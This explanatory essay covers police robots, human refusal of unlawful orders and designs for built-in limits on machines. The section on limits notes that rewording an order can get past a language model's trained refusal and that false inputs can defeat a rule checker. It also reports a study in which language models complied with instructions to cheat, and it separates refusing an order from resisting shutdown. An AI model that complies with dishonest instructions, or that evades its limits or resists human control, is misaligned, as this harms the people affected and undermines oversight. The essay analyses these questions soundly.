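# Robots without built-in limits in police and covert operations

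## Robots in police and intelligence work today

Police robots are machines that law enforcement agencies use to search, inspect, patrol and, rarely, apply force. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, uses a broad definition that includes any mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result. This covers flying drones as well as the tracked machines that bomb squads send towards suspicious packages. Most police robots carry cameras but no weapons, and officers use them to look into places where a person could not safely go. Intelligence services also use robots, mainly drones, and like the police have used them to kill, but they disclose much less about their robots than the police do.

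An officer can refuse an unlawful order, but a robot will carry it out unless someone has designed it not to. This difference matters more when the robot does more of the work by itself, because fewer people, or no one, can then refuse to take part.

### How much a robot does by itself

A remote-controlled robot moves, and uses force if it can, only when a remote human operator commands it. Bomb-disposal robots are the standard police example. Software may still help the operator a little. Isaacs and colleagues describe some bomb-disposal robots that avoid an obstacle the operator steers them towards, or help with gripping an object.

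A semi-autonomous robot does part of a task by itself while a person sets the goal, watches and can override it. Some police drones now work this way. Chula Vista, California, began sending drones from the roof of its police headquarters to emergency calls in 2018. Operators controlled them from an operations centre, and within about five years the drones had responded to more than 16,000 calls. Newer systems also automate takeoff. *DFR for Academic Campuses* (DFR stands for "drone as first responder"), by the American manufacturer Skydio, describes a drone that takes off by itself when an emergency call comes in and streams video to the dispatcher and to the officers on their way, who decide what to do when they arrive.

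An autonomous robot carries out a general instruction without supervision. The K5, a wheeled robot from the American company Knightscope, can patrol this way, and New York's police announced in 2023 that they would send one to Times Square and its subway station. Such machines are still uncommon. NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites a count by the news outlet Proof News, which found at least 21 security robot systems deployed across the United States in a decade.

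These grades describe a robot's task more than the robot itself. Operators can drive Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, with a controller or send it along a mapped route, and its grade changes accordingly. A robot that moves without supervision does not necessarily use force without supervision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A K5 on patrol is unarmed, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

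Most police robots are still remote-controlled, including bomb-disposal machines and nearly all the robots that American agencies describe in their latest policies and purchase records.

### Limits, covert operations and accountability

A built-in limit is a constraint in a robot's hardware, software or training that stops it from doing certain things even when its operator orders it to. One example is collision avoidance that the operator cannot switch off. Lacking a weapon is not a built-in limit, because people can add one. In 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman with it. A written rule against arming a robot is not a built-in limit either, because it works only as far as the people who handle the robot obey it.

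A covert operation is a state operation planned so that the sponsoring government can hide and deny its role. Detectives watching a house from an unmarked van are working secretly but not covertly in this sense, because their force will acknowledge the surveillance if the case comes to court. The act itself may be public in a covert operation. The killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun, was world news at once, but no government claimed it at the time.

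People are accountable for an act when they can be identified as responsible for it, have to explain it, and face consequences if it was wrong. Deniability undermines this because nobody can demand an explanation from a person they cannot name. Police work is normally more open than covert operations, and for some police robots the public can read the rules on who may use them and what records must be kept.

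### What police forces use and buy

New York's police publish unusually detailed rules for their robots. NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a policy dated 4 February, covers three ground robots. Digidog, the department's Boston Dynamics robot dog, weighs about 70 pounds. PackBot runs on tracks and has an arm that can lift up to 44 pounds. Avatar, the smallest at 25 pounds, can work up to about 300 metres from its operator. A trained operator at the scene steers each robot continuously with a handheld controller. Software helps Digidog walk and climb stairs but makes no decisions about people, and the department does not use facial recognition with any of the three.

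In New York's police department, a supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate for an incident. The department does not ask a court first because, it says, it uses the robots only in emergencies. It forbids officers to use them for routine patrol, surveillance, traffic enforcement or crowd control, to immobilise a suspect, or as weapons. The policy describes no mechanism in the robots that would stop an officer from breaking these rules.

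Under the same policy, officers log the date, time, place and purpose of each deployment, together with the operator and the person who authorised it. Misuse can bring disciplinary or criminal penalties. But the department keeps none of the video or sound that the robots transmit, so an investigator could not use it to check an operator's account.

Spot has spread well beyond New York. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police tactical units) in the United States and Canada have it, according to Boston Dynamics figures published in The Star's *A US$100,000 robot dog is becoming standard in policing* (2025). The most contested recent prospective buyer is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE posted the planned purchase in a public database on 27 August 2026, and the technology news site 404 Media reported it the next day.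 The entry gave a price of $1 million to $2 million and ruled out a competition between suppliers, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026) reported that ICE also posted a market-research notice with draft specifications.

The purchase went through within a month. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found a record of a $1,304,296 contract that ICE signed on 25 September with the distributor RADeCO, the only bidder. The contract covers Cerberus, a customised Spot that RADeCO sells for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The Next Web gives a list price of about $75,000 for an ordinary Spot. At that price, the money would buy about seventeen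 robots at most, and probably fewer with the extra equipment.

ICE says it wants robot dogs for inspection. Its notice, quoted in *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (Barr, 2026), asks for "a remotely operated robotic capability" to assess hazards before staff go in, so a person drives the robot or at most sends it along a route. The places to be inspected include tunnels at the south-western border, according to *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026). RADeCO's software sends the hazard readings to a phone app, and officers decide how to respond. In NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026), an ICE spokesperson likewise described the robot as an extra tool that lets officers make better-informed decisions.

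There is no sign of weapons in the procurement record. If ICE wanted to add them, the publicly documented obstacle would be Boston Dynamics' contract terms, which forbid customers to arm its robots. The company also requires American police users to publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start. It did not answer questions from the Boston radio station WBUR, whose report NHPR republished, about what happens to a customer who breaks these terms. Semafor reported that the company dropped one police sale after employees objected to the use of flash-bang grenades. Refusing a sale is a check on misuse, but the company can use it only before it delivers the robot.

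Some schools are now installing drones that can hurt people. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, installs boxes of small drones in school buildings under the name Campus Guardian Angel. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) counted at least nine schools due to receive them, with three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. However, The Current (2026) had already reported that one of the five schools selected in Georgia would not take part. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, was the first to install the system. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported that 39 drones were planned for the school.

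The sequence begins when a teacher presses a panic button or, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), when an AI-enabled camera detects a weapon. The alarm goes to a control room in Austin, where pilots launch drones in groups of three and fly them towards the attacker using onboard cameras and a three-dimensional model of the building. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the drones start with a siren and an order to drop the gun and lie down. If the person does not surrender, the drones use pepper spray. They can also ram someone at 60 miles an hour.

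AI can raise the alarm in this system, but a human pilot, who works for the company and not the police, makes every decision to use force. Some pilots come from the military or SWAT teams and others from competitive drone racing, and DroneXL notes that some are as young as 18. Local police can watch the live video, but Mithril reserves its pilots' right to act independently during an attack, though Marston says the company would defer to the police in most cases. Curtis Lavarello, a school-security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a drone might hit a fleeing student or that a pilot might mistake a police officer for the attacker. It is unclear how the pilot, the company, the school and the police who were watching would then share responsibility.

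It is also unclear how well the drones would work. By late July nobody had used them in a real shooting. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still led with the promise to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, but that figure is the company's own target. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the online demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, and Blad reports that the drones cannot get through a closed door until someone opens it.

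Chinese cities have given their robots more autonomy but no means of using force. Hangzhou's first squad of 15 traffic robots went on duty on 1 May 2026, according to the Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). Each robot, a model called the T2, is 1.88 metres tall, moves on wheels and swings its arms in time with the traffic lights. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that the T2 can spot e-bike riders without helmets and warn them. A similar robot in Shenzhen detects violations and warns drivers at a junction with no traffic police present, according to the Shenzhen government's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026).

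The AI in these robots judges that someone has broken a rule and addresses that person directly, tasks that the New York and ICE robots leave to people. The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* reports that the Hangzhou robots record a violation and send the file to a police centre, where a person decides what happens next. If the software misidentifies someone, the immediate result is an undeserved warning, and an officer can catch the error before any penalty follows.

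So far, the robots that judge people by themselves cannot use force, and human pilots control the ones that can hurt people. No technical barrier prevents combining these two abilities in one robot. EFF argues that in the United States, whether police drones carry weapons depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on law. Manufacturers can revise those commitments, as Skydio's chief executive did when he disowned earlier statements about armed military drones.

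A person operating a robot by remote control can still refuse an order as a matter of conscience. But one operator may be able to do what once took several officers at the scene, any of whom might have refused, and each task that passes from the operator to software removes another chance for a person to refuse.

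## What human refusal does when an order is unlawful

Using robots means fewer people can refuse an unlawful order. Whether that matters depends on how often people refuse such orders and what refusing achieves. The legal duty of soldiers and police officers to refuse is clear only in extreme cases, and even then many obey.

### The legal duty

A manifestly unlawful order is one that would be obviously illegal to any ordinary person who received it. The ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, sets a broader duty in its teaching material, telling soldiers that they must refuse any order they believe to be unlawful. Courts mostly enforce the duty to refuse indirectly, by convicting people who obeyed a manifestly unlawful order and rejecting the excuse that it came from a superior.

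The leading American case came out of the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in South Vietnam, and a court-martial later convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 of them. Calley said that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the killings, which Medina denied. The trial judge told the jury that a soldier must respond "not as a machine, but as a person", and that orders are no excuse if the accused knew they were unlawful, or if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, Quinn (1973) approved the instruction on unlawful orders and upheld the conviction for the US Court of Military Appeals.

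Calley's lawyers wanted a test that allowed conviction only if someone of "the commonest understanding" would have seen that the order was illegal. In *United States v. Calley*, Chief Judge Darden dissented partly on similar grounds. He thought the ordinary-person test was too strict for combat because it punishes people whose training inclines them to obey. Judge Quinn agreed that soldiers under fire cannot make refined legal judgements, but noted that killing captives who offer no resistance had been murder under American law for a century.

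Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a similar test. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* lists three conditions that must all be met for a person who commits a crime under orders to escape responsibility: the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse matters mainly for war crimes.

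Lawyers disagree about how coherent Article 33 is. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders coercive orders*, regards it as a mature rule that makes a limited allowance for instinctive obedience. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German foreign ministry lawyer writing in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, sees it as a compromise between states that wanted no such defence and states, chiefly the United States, that wanted to protect their soldiers. He also criticises the court's first ruling on the article, which limited the defence to people who commit a crime themselves and excluded those who only help. He points out that someone who organises supplies from a distant command centre may find it even harder to tell that an order is criminal. Robot operations depend on people in that position, such as a technician who prepares a machine without knowing its target.

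Article 33 covers only the international crimes that the court can try, so it would rarely apply to an ordinary police shooting. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are more relevant to police, although they are not a treaty and states have to put them into national law. Principle 25 asks governments to ensure that officers face no criminal or disciplinary sanction for refusing an order to use force that would breach the principles, or for reporting such force by others. Under Principle 26, officers cannot plead that they were following orders if the force killed or seriously injured someone, they knew the order was manifestly unlawful, and they had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. This is more lenient than the test in Calley's case, which required only that an ordinary person would have known the order was unlawful. The superiors who gave the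 order are responsible either way. The principles also apply to soldiers and state security forces when they exercise police powers.

Principle 25 addresses a practical weakness of the duty to refuse, which is that refusing can be dangerous. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order may never face a court. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that under American military law a soldier who refused an order counted as guilty of disobedience until he proved at his court-martial that the order was illegal, and that this defence rarely succeeded.

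National rules on when a soldier may refuse an order also differ. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, write that soldiers in the United States may refuse only clearly unlawful orders, while those in Germany may also refuse orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, warns that officers who reject every lawful order they consider harmful would be putting their own judgement above that of the elected government. If a lawful order seems to threaten the constitution, he proposes that officers object in writing and send a copy to an inspector general, while the commander keeps the power to go ahead.

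### Refusing, delaying, reporting and testifying

A subordinate who thinks an order is wrong can refuse it, delay it, report it or testify about it later. People did all of these at My Lai, with very different results.

Calley ordered Private James Dursi to shoot a group of villagers whom soldiers had forced into a ditch, and Dursi refused. Robert Maples also refused. In testimony reproduced by Famous Trials, a website of court records, he said that Calley had asked him to use his machine gun. Their refusals did not save the villagers, because Calley and another soldier, Paul Meadlo, shot them with their own rifles. Maples remembered that Meadlo was crying as he fired.

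Others avoided taking part or delayed some of the killing. According to a letter that the Army investigator William Wilson later received, one soldier shot himself in the foot so that a helicopter would take him away. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting the operation, recalled in a published talk, *Hugh Thompson*, that he landed near a bunker where civilians were hiding. The soldiers there told him they would get the people out with a grenade. He asked them to wait, coaxed out nine or ten people himself and persuaded a gunship pilot to fly them to safety in two trips.

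Before noon that day, Thompson also reported what he had seen, and other aircrew confirmed it. *Reports of the Incident*, Digital History's extract from the Army's official inquiry, traces his report up the chain of command. Major Frederic Watke, Thompson's company commander, passed it to the commander of the ground operation, who replied that he could find nothing to support it. Watke thought this was a lie but did nothing more until ten that night. In the afternoon a colonel ordered troops back to the village to count the dead, but the division's commander, Major General Samuel Koster, cancelled the order. The inquiry concluded that Koster and his deputy received a muted version of Thompson's report, which still alleged indiscriminate killing, and kept it inside the division although regulations required them to send it higher. These officers could also have refused to go along, but they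 used their discretion to suppress the report.

The cover-up lasted more than a year, until a veteran's letter prompted an investigation, according to EBSCO's *Calley Is Court-Martialed for My Lai Massacre*. Testimony then helped to establish responsibility, which the refusals and the report had not done. Thompson gave evidence to the Senate and to Army investigators, and Quinn relied on the evidence of "Meadlo and others" in upholding Calley's conviction. Meadlo had obeyed, so even a man who carries out an unlawful order can help to establish responsibility afterwards. But human memory is imperfect. Calley's lawyer challenged Maples for remembering things at the trial that he had earlier told investigators he never saw. Video from a robot might settle such a dispute, but only if the force kept it.

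General Xu Qinxian refused at a much higher rank. On 18 May 1989 his superiors ordered him to send the 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law against pro-democracy protesters. According to his court-martial record, given in English in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), the force was 15,000 troops with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Xu told his superiors that soldiers could not separate "good people and bad people" in the crowds. He suggested holding the troops outside the city while political leaders discussed the matter. When that failed he refused to command the operation, but under pressure he passed the order by telephone to his army's political commissar.

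Xu's refusal did not stop the army. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reports that the 38th Army went in under a new commander and became notorious for shooting protesters and bystanders. The crackdown killed hundreds of people, and by some estimates thousands. Xu was tried on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025), and sentenced to five years in prison. A leaked video of the trial made his reasons public more than three decades later. Historians value the video partly because his superiors had given the martial-law orders orally, leaving no written record.

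The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders might not have covered Xu. His superiors told him to deploy armed troops, which is not on its face an order to kill civilians. He refused because he foresaw that it would lead to civilian deaths. A rule that allowed refusal only of obvious crimes would not have let him refuse before the troops entered the city, when refusal could have done the most good.

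### How readily people obey

The Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst (2025) surveyed 818 active-duty US service members and found that 80% understood their duty to refuse unlawful orders. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2025), 9% said they would "obey any order" and 9% did not know. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, says it is "a murkier question" whether they would actually disobey.

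The best-known evidence on what people actually do comes from Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist who began his obedience experiments in 1961. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes 40 men who thought they were helping with research on memory. Each man tested a "learner" in the next room and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up through 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards stopped answering. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four set phrases. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted had predicted that about one person in a thousand would.

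Milgram then changed the arrangement to see what would make people stop.

| Arrangement | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant has to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Another person gives the shocks and the participant does a supporting task | 37 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |

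Three of these results are relevant to robots. People obeyed more when they were further from the victim, and a remote operator is further away than an officer at the scene. They also obeyed more when someone else did the harmful part. They obeyed far less after seeing other people refuse, but an operator working alone will not see anyone refuse.

Modern ethics rules prevent an exact repetition of Milgram's experiment, so for *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's comparable version, most people who passed this point went on to the end. Burger found that 28 of 40 participants (70%) were willing to continue past 150 volts, against 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's version. Seeing someone else refuse had much less effect than it did in Milgram's work. When an actor playing a fellow teacher refused first, 19 of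 30 participants (63%) still continued. Burger used one refuser and Milgram two, which may explain part of the difference, but Burger's result shows that one person's refusal does not always lead others to refuse.

The experiments may exaggerate obedience to truly harmful orders. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so some of those who obeyed may have guessed that the shocks were fake. Unlike police officers or soldiers, Milgram's volunteers could trust a university to keep the learner safe, which made obeying easier. But they also risked no punishment for walking out, while Xu went to prison. We therefore cannot use the percentages to estimate how many officers would refuse an order to shoot, but comparing them across the different arrangements shows how strongly the organisation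 of a task can affect whether people refuse.

### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose an operation needs 20 people, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If robots let a single operator do the same work, the chance of a refusal falls to 5%. The 5% rate is illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate and it must depend heavily on the order. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar argument about repressive governments that no longer need human cooperation.

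A refusal stops the operation only if the commander cannot manage without the person who refused. Calley could manage without the soldiers who refused, and Xu's superiors could manage without him. Suppose the commander has one reserve for each of the 20 posts, and each person refuses with probability 5%. Both people available for a given post refuse with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that at least one post stays empty is then 1 − 0.9975²⁰, about 5%. That is still about twenty times the 0.25% chance for a single operator with one reserve, but without reserves the team's chance would be about 64%.

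Members of a unit do not decide independently, because they have the same training, hear the same briefing and often come from the same background. In the extreme case they all decide alike, so there is a 5% chance that all 20 refuse and a 95% chance that nobody does. The chance of at least one refusal is then only 5%, the same as with a single operator. But those refusals would be much harder to overcome, because the commander would lose the whole unit at once. If each person decided independently with a 5% chance of refusing, three or more of the 20 would refuse only about 7.5% of the time.

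Splitting up the work can also make each person less likely to refuse. In Milgram's experiments, the share who refused fell from 35% to 7.5% when someone else gave the shocks. If splitting a task among 20 people caused a similar drop, from 5% to 1% per person, the chance of at least one refusal would fall from 64% to 18%. The team's chance would match a lone operator's 5% only if each member's chance fell to about 0.26%. Dividing the work therefore probably still makes a refusal more likely, but by less than if each person's chance of refusing stayed the same.

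Refusals can also spread. When one person refuses openly, others learn that they are not alone in their doubts, and they may expect a milder punishment if many refuse together. Commanders therefore have a reason to prevent this. Wu Renhua, a historian interviewed by The New York Times, thinks Xu's superiors may have summoned generals one at a time to stop them from sharing their concerns.

### When security forces change sides

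Mass protests provide the best evidence that many refusals together can be decisive. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them aimed at overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces refused to carry out repression or changed sides. This may be partly because soldiers have more reason to abandon a government that already looks likely to fall. But a government that can't rely on its soldiers and police also loses its main means of staying in power by force.

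Governments know that soldiers may refuse orders to act against a crowd, and they make refusal less likely by recruiting people unlikely to sympathise with it. Sharon Nepstad, in *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013), compared three uprisings that began in 2011. Egypt's army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak, Bahrain's forces stayed loyal to the monarchy, and Syria's forces split. She explains the differences partly by what soldiers stood to gain or lose if the government fell, and partly by their ties to the protesters. Bahrain's Sunni rulers had filled their forces largely with Sunnis, including recruits from abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia.

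Robots without built-in limits would further weaken human refusal as a check on unlawful orders, because they have no sympathies and no fear of prosecution. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this point about what they call AI henchmen, which are AI agents that are loyal to a principal and break the law whenever doing so serves that principal. They imagine a president who orders a special forces team to assassinate a political rival. Human members would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but the threat of prison would not deter AI agents.

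### Abuses that nobody ordered

A sceptic can reply that this gives people too much credit. Most of Milgram's participants obeyed, and so did the troops who entered Beijing. People also commit abuses that nobody ordered, and My Lai was one of these if Medina told the truth. He testified that he had ordered his men to burn the houses and kill the livestock, and had told them not to kill women and children. In that case the soldiers' freedom to depart from orders made the massacre possible. In policing, abuse without orders is probably more common than abuse under orders, because officers usually decide for themselves when to use force. Nobody ordered the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin to kneel on George Floyd's neck in 2020, and the three officers with him did not stop him.

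Having more people in an operation also makes it more likely that someone commits an abuse nobody ordered. If each of 20 armed officers has a 1% chance of committing a serious abuse during an operation, the chance that at least one does is 18%, compared with 1% for a single operator. Suppose one operation in a hundred involves an unlawful order, and each officer has a 5% chance of refusing it. Of 1,000 operations by teams of 20, ten would involve unlawful orders, and at least one officer would refuse in about six of those. About 180 of the 1,000 would involve an unordered abuse. These figures are invented to illustrate how replacing people with robots could reduce the number of abuses even while removing a check on unlawful orders.

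The number of cases does not measure how much harm each one does. An officer who loses control usually harms the people within reach, and colleagues or courts can sometimes step in. An unlawful order from the top can turn a whole force against a city, and the people who would normally investigate may answer to whoever gave it. Refusal therefore matters most in the rare cases where the other checks have failed. Remote control does not remove the risk of abuse that nobody ordered, because the operator can still act out of anger or prejudice and may have no colleague close enough to notice.

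## Built-in limits in machines and whether they hold

Machines that block certain commands are already common. A lift will not move with its doors open, whichever button a passenger presses, and many automatic cars will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake. Building a police robot without such limits is therefore a design choice. A built-in limit could also stop an operator from misusing a robot on their own initiative. But it is difficult to build one that distinguishes unlawful uses from lawful ones and still works when someone is trying to get round it.

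### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a police commander orders a drone to pepper-spray people sitting peacefully on the steps of a courthouse. Assume the order is unlawful because nobody there is threatening anyone. Designers could try to stop the drone from obeying with a lockout, a rule checker, an order test or a trained refusal.

A lockout blocks an action under a fixed condition, such as the drone's location, without assessing the order. The drone's software compares its satellite position with a map of restricted areas and keeps the spray valve shut inside them. If the courthouse is on the map, the lockout blocks the commander's order. It also blocks an order to spray a man who is attacking people with a knife on the same steps, yet the drone would still spray peaceful protesters one street away. Lockouts therefore suit actions that are almost always wrong. They are easy to test, and rewording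 an order does not bypass them.

Whoever controls the software can remove a lockout. DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones, used to stop its drones from taking off in restricted areas such as major airports. In January 2025 it replaced this block in the United States with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. Hardware is harder to change, but a robot built without a weapon mount can still be used as a weapon. In 2016 the Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot.

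A rule checker sits between the software that decides what to do and the motors or weapons that do it. The best-known design is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed with US Army funding for armed military drones. Before the drone fires, the governor turns sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and checks them against prohibitions, which come mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, which come from the mission's orders. The governor lets the weapon fire only if the software has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm to civilians is acceptable for a target of that importance.

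Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where its mission allowed attacks. When the drone's control software proposed an attack, the governor blocked it because the cemetery fell under a ban on attacking cultural property, and reported which rule had applied. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor searched the available weapons and release points until it found a combination that spared both buildings but still put the people in the taxi at risk.

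For the drone at the courthouse, the obligation might be to spray when someone faces imminent injury. The camera software classifies the people on the steps as seated and unarmed, so no obligation applies and the valve stays shut. Because the governor blocks force unless a rule calls for it, the valve would stay shut even if the designers forgot to prohibit spraying peaceful protesters.

The governor depends on the quality of the information it receives. Arkin's team acknowledged that the design assumes accurate identification of targets, which is hard to achieve in combat and would also be hard in a crowd. A determined commander could exploit the governor's dependence on human inputs without deleting any rules. In the prototype, people set the required level of certainty before each mission, and an operator could switch off individual rules, although changes to the permanent rules from the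 laws of war needed a special two-key permission. On the prototype's illustrative scale, a target of the lowest importance justified no collateral damage, while one of the highest importance justified even a high level, so whoever rates the target can decide how much collateral damage the governor allows.

An order test works earlier, when the robot receives the order. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, built one that checks five conditions: whether the robot knows how to carry out the order, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether the speaker has the standing to give the order, and whether the action would break a rule. If a condition fails, the robot rejects the order and gives the reason. In a demonstration in 2015, an experimenter told a small humanoid robot to walk forward off the edge of a table. The robot refused, saying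 there was no support ahead, but walked forward after the experimenter promised to catch it.

In Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, Scheutz says his robot follows a general rule that if an instructed action could cause harm, the robot is "allowed to not perform it". The rule permits refusal but doesn't require it, so the designers still have to decide how much harm should lead to a refusal. He admits that his programs are far from handling everyday cases, such as a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks so that the robot throws the ball out of a window.

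At the courthouse, the commander is authorized to give orders, but this order fails the last condition, and the drone says that the spray would hurt people who pose no threat. The commander might reply that the people on the steps were throwing bottles a minute ago. Software that accepts a promise to catch a falling robot might accept this claim too. If it accepted no such claims, it would reject lawful orders based on something an officer saw but the camera did not record.

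Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond to instructions in ordinary words, can turn a spoken order into a plan for a robot. Their usual limit is trained refusal. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further so that it tends to decline harmful requests. In one method, Constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of written principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. After training, answers are not checked against a separate list of rules. The refusal is a tendency spread across the model's billions of internal numbers, so nobody can read it as they could read Arkin's prohibitions.

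A trained refusal can cover situations that nobody listed. A model would probably refuse an order to spray peaceful protesters if the order described them that way. But it might comply with an order to run a dispersal routine at a set of coordinates, because that wording doesn't show who is there.

Designers have good reason to combine these limits, because each fails in a different way. Rewording an order might defeat a trained refusal but would not open a locked valve. A lockout cannot distinguish protesters from a man with a knife, but a rule checker with good cameras might. If the commander marks the crowd as violent in the system that feeds the rule checker and the language model, however, both may fail.

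### Refusing an order and resisting control

A robot that can refuse an order can still be under human control, because refusing is different from resisting correction or shutdown. If the drone refuses to spray, it keeps the valve shut, and the commander can still land it, switch it off or send officers instead. It would be resisting if it ignored a command to land or blocked the operator's controls. When James Dursi refused to shoot villagers at My Lai, he withheld his own help and did not try to take command from Calley.

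A robot that refuses an order to stop, such as a drone that refuses to land, is also resisting control. Designers can avoid this by applying limits only to orders that start or continue an action and making the robot obey every order to stop. They have to define stopping carefully, because a drone that cuts its motors above a crowd will fall on people.

In *I, Spy Robot*, Lin and Ford describe a commander who orders a robot to fire a missile at a house that supposedly holds enemy fighters, but the robot's sensors show that the people inside are civilians. They ask whether a robot with better information should refuse, given that a chain of command and its accountability depend on people following orders. A robot that refuses and reports why does less damage to the chain of command than this suggests, because the commander learns about the civilians, remains in charge, and can no longer claim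 not to have known.

A mistaken refusal can still do harm. If a drone in an American school refused to spray a gunman because its software mistook his rifle for a broom, children could die while the pilot looked for another way to stop him. Such a mistake is least dangerous where an officer can quickly do the job instead, but police often send robots where officers cannot go.

### When people ask machines to cheat

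The most detailed experiments on how people instruct machines, and whether the machines comply, are about cheating for small sums of money. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a task in which participants see a die roll in private and report the result. Over ten rolls, participants earned one US cent for each reported one, two cents for each two, and so on up to six, so always reporting a six earned the most.

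In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number the die could show | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
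| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to use a machine. About half did, and their honesty fell in almost the same way.

People cheated more when they could be less explicit. Someone writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone turning a dial towards profit never has to spell out a lie. A commander may likewise hesitate to order a drone to spray peaceful people but readily tell it to clear the steps by six o'clock. That instruction would pass an order test. To prevent the abuse, a limit would have to check the action the software then chose, as Arkin's governor does.

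The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine agent. They recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents, who earned a bonus for following the instructions. People requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

Machines were far more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat fully. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time. Human agents often gave up the bonus and reported honestly. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the research, puts human compliance at 42%. It gives 93% for GPT-4 in the direct comparison with people, which used a slightly different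 sample of instructions from the test of all four models. The gap remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions written for humans and gave humans those written for machines.

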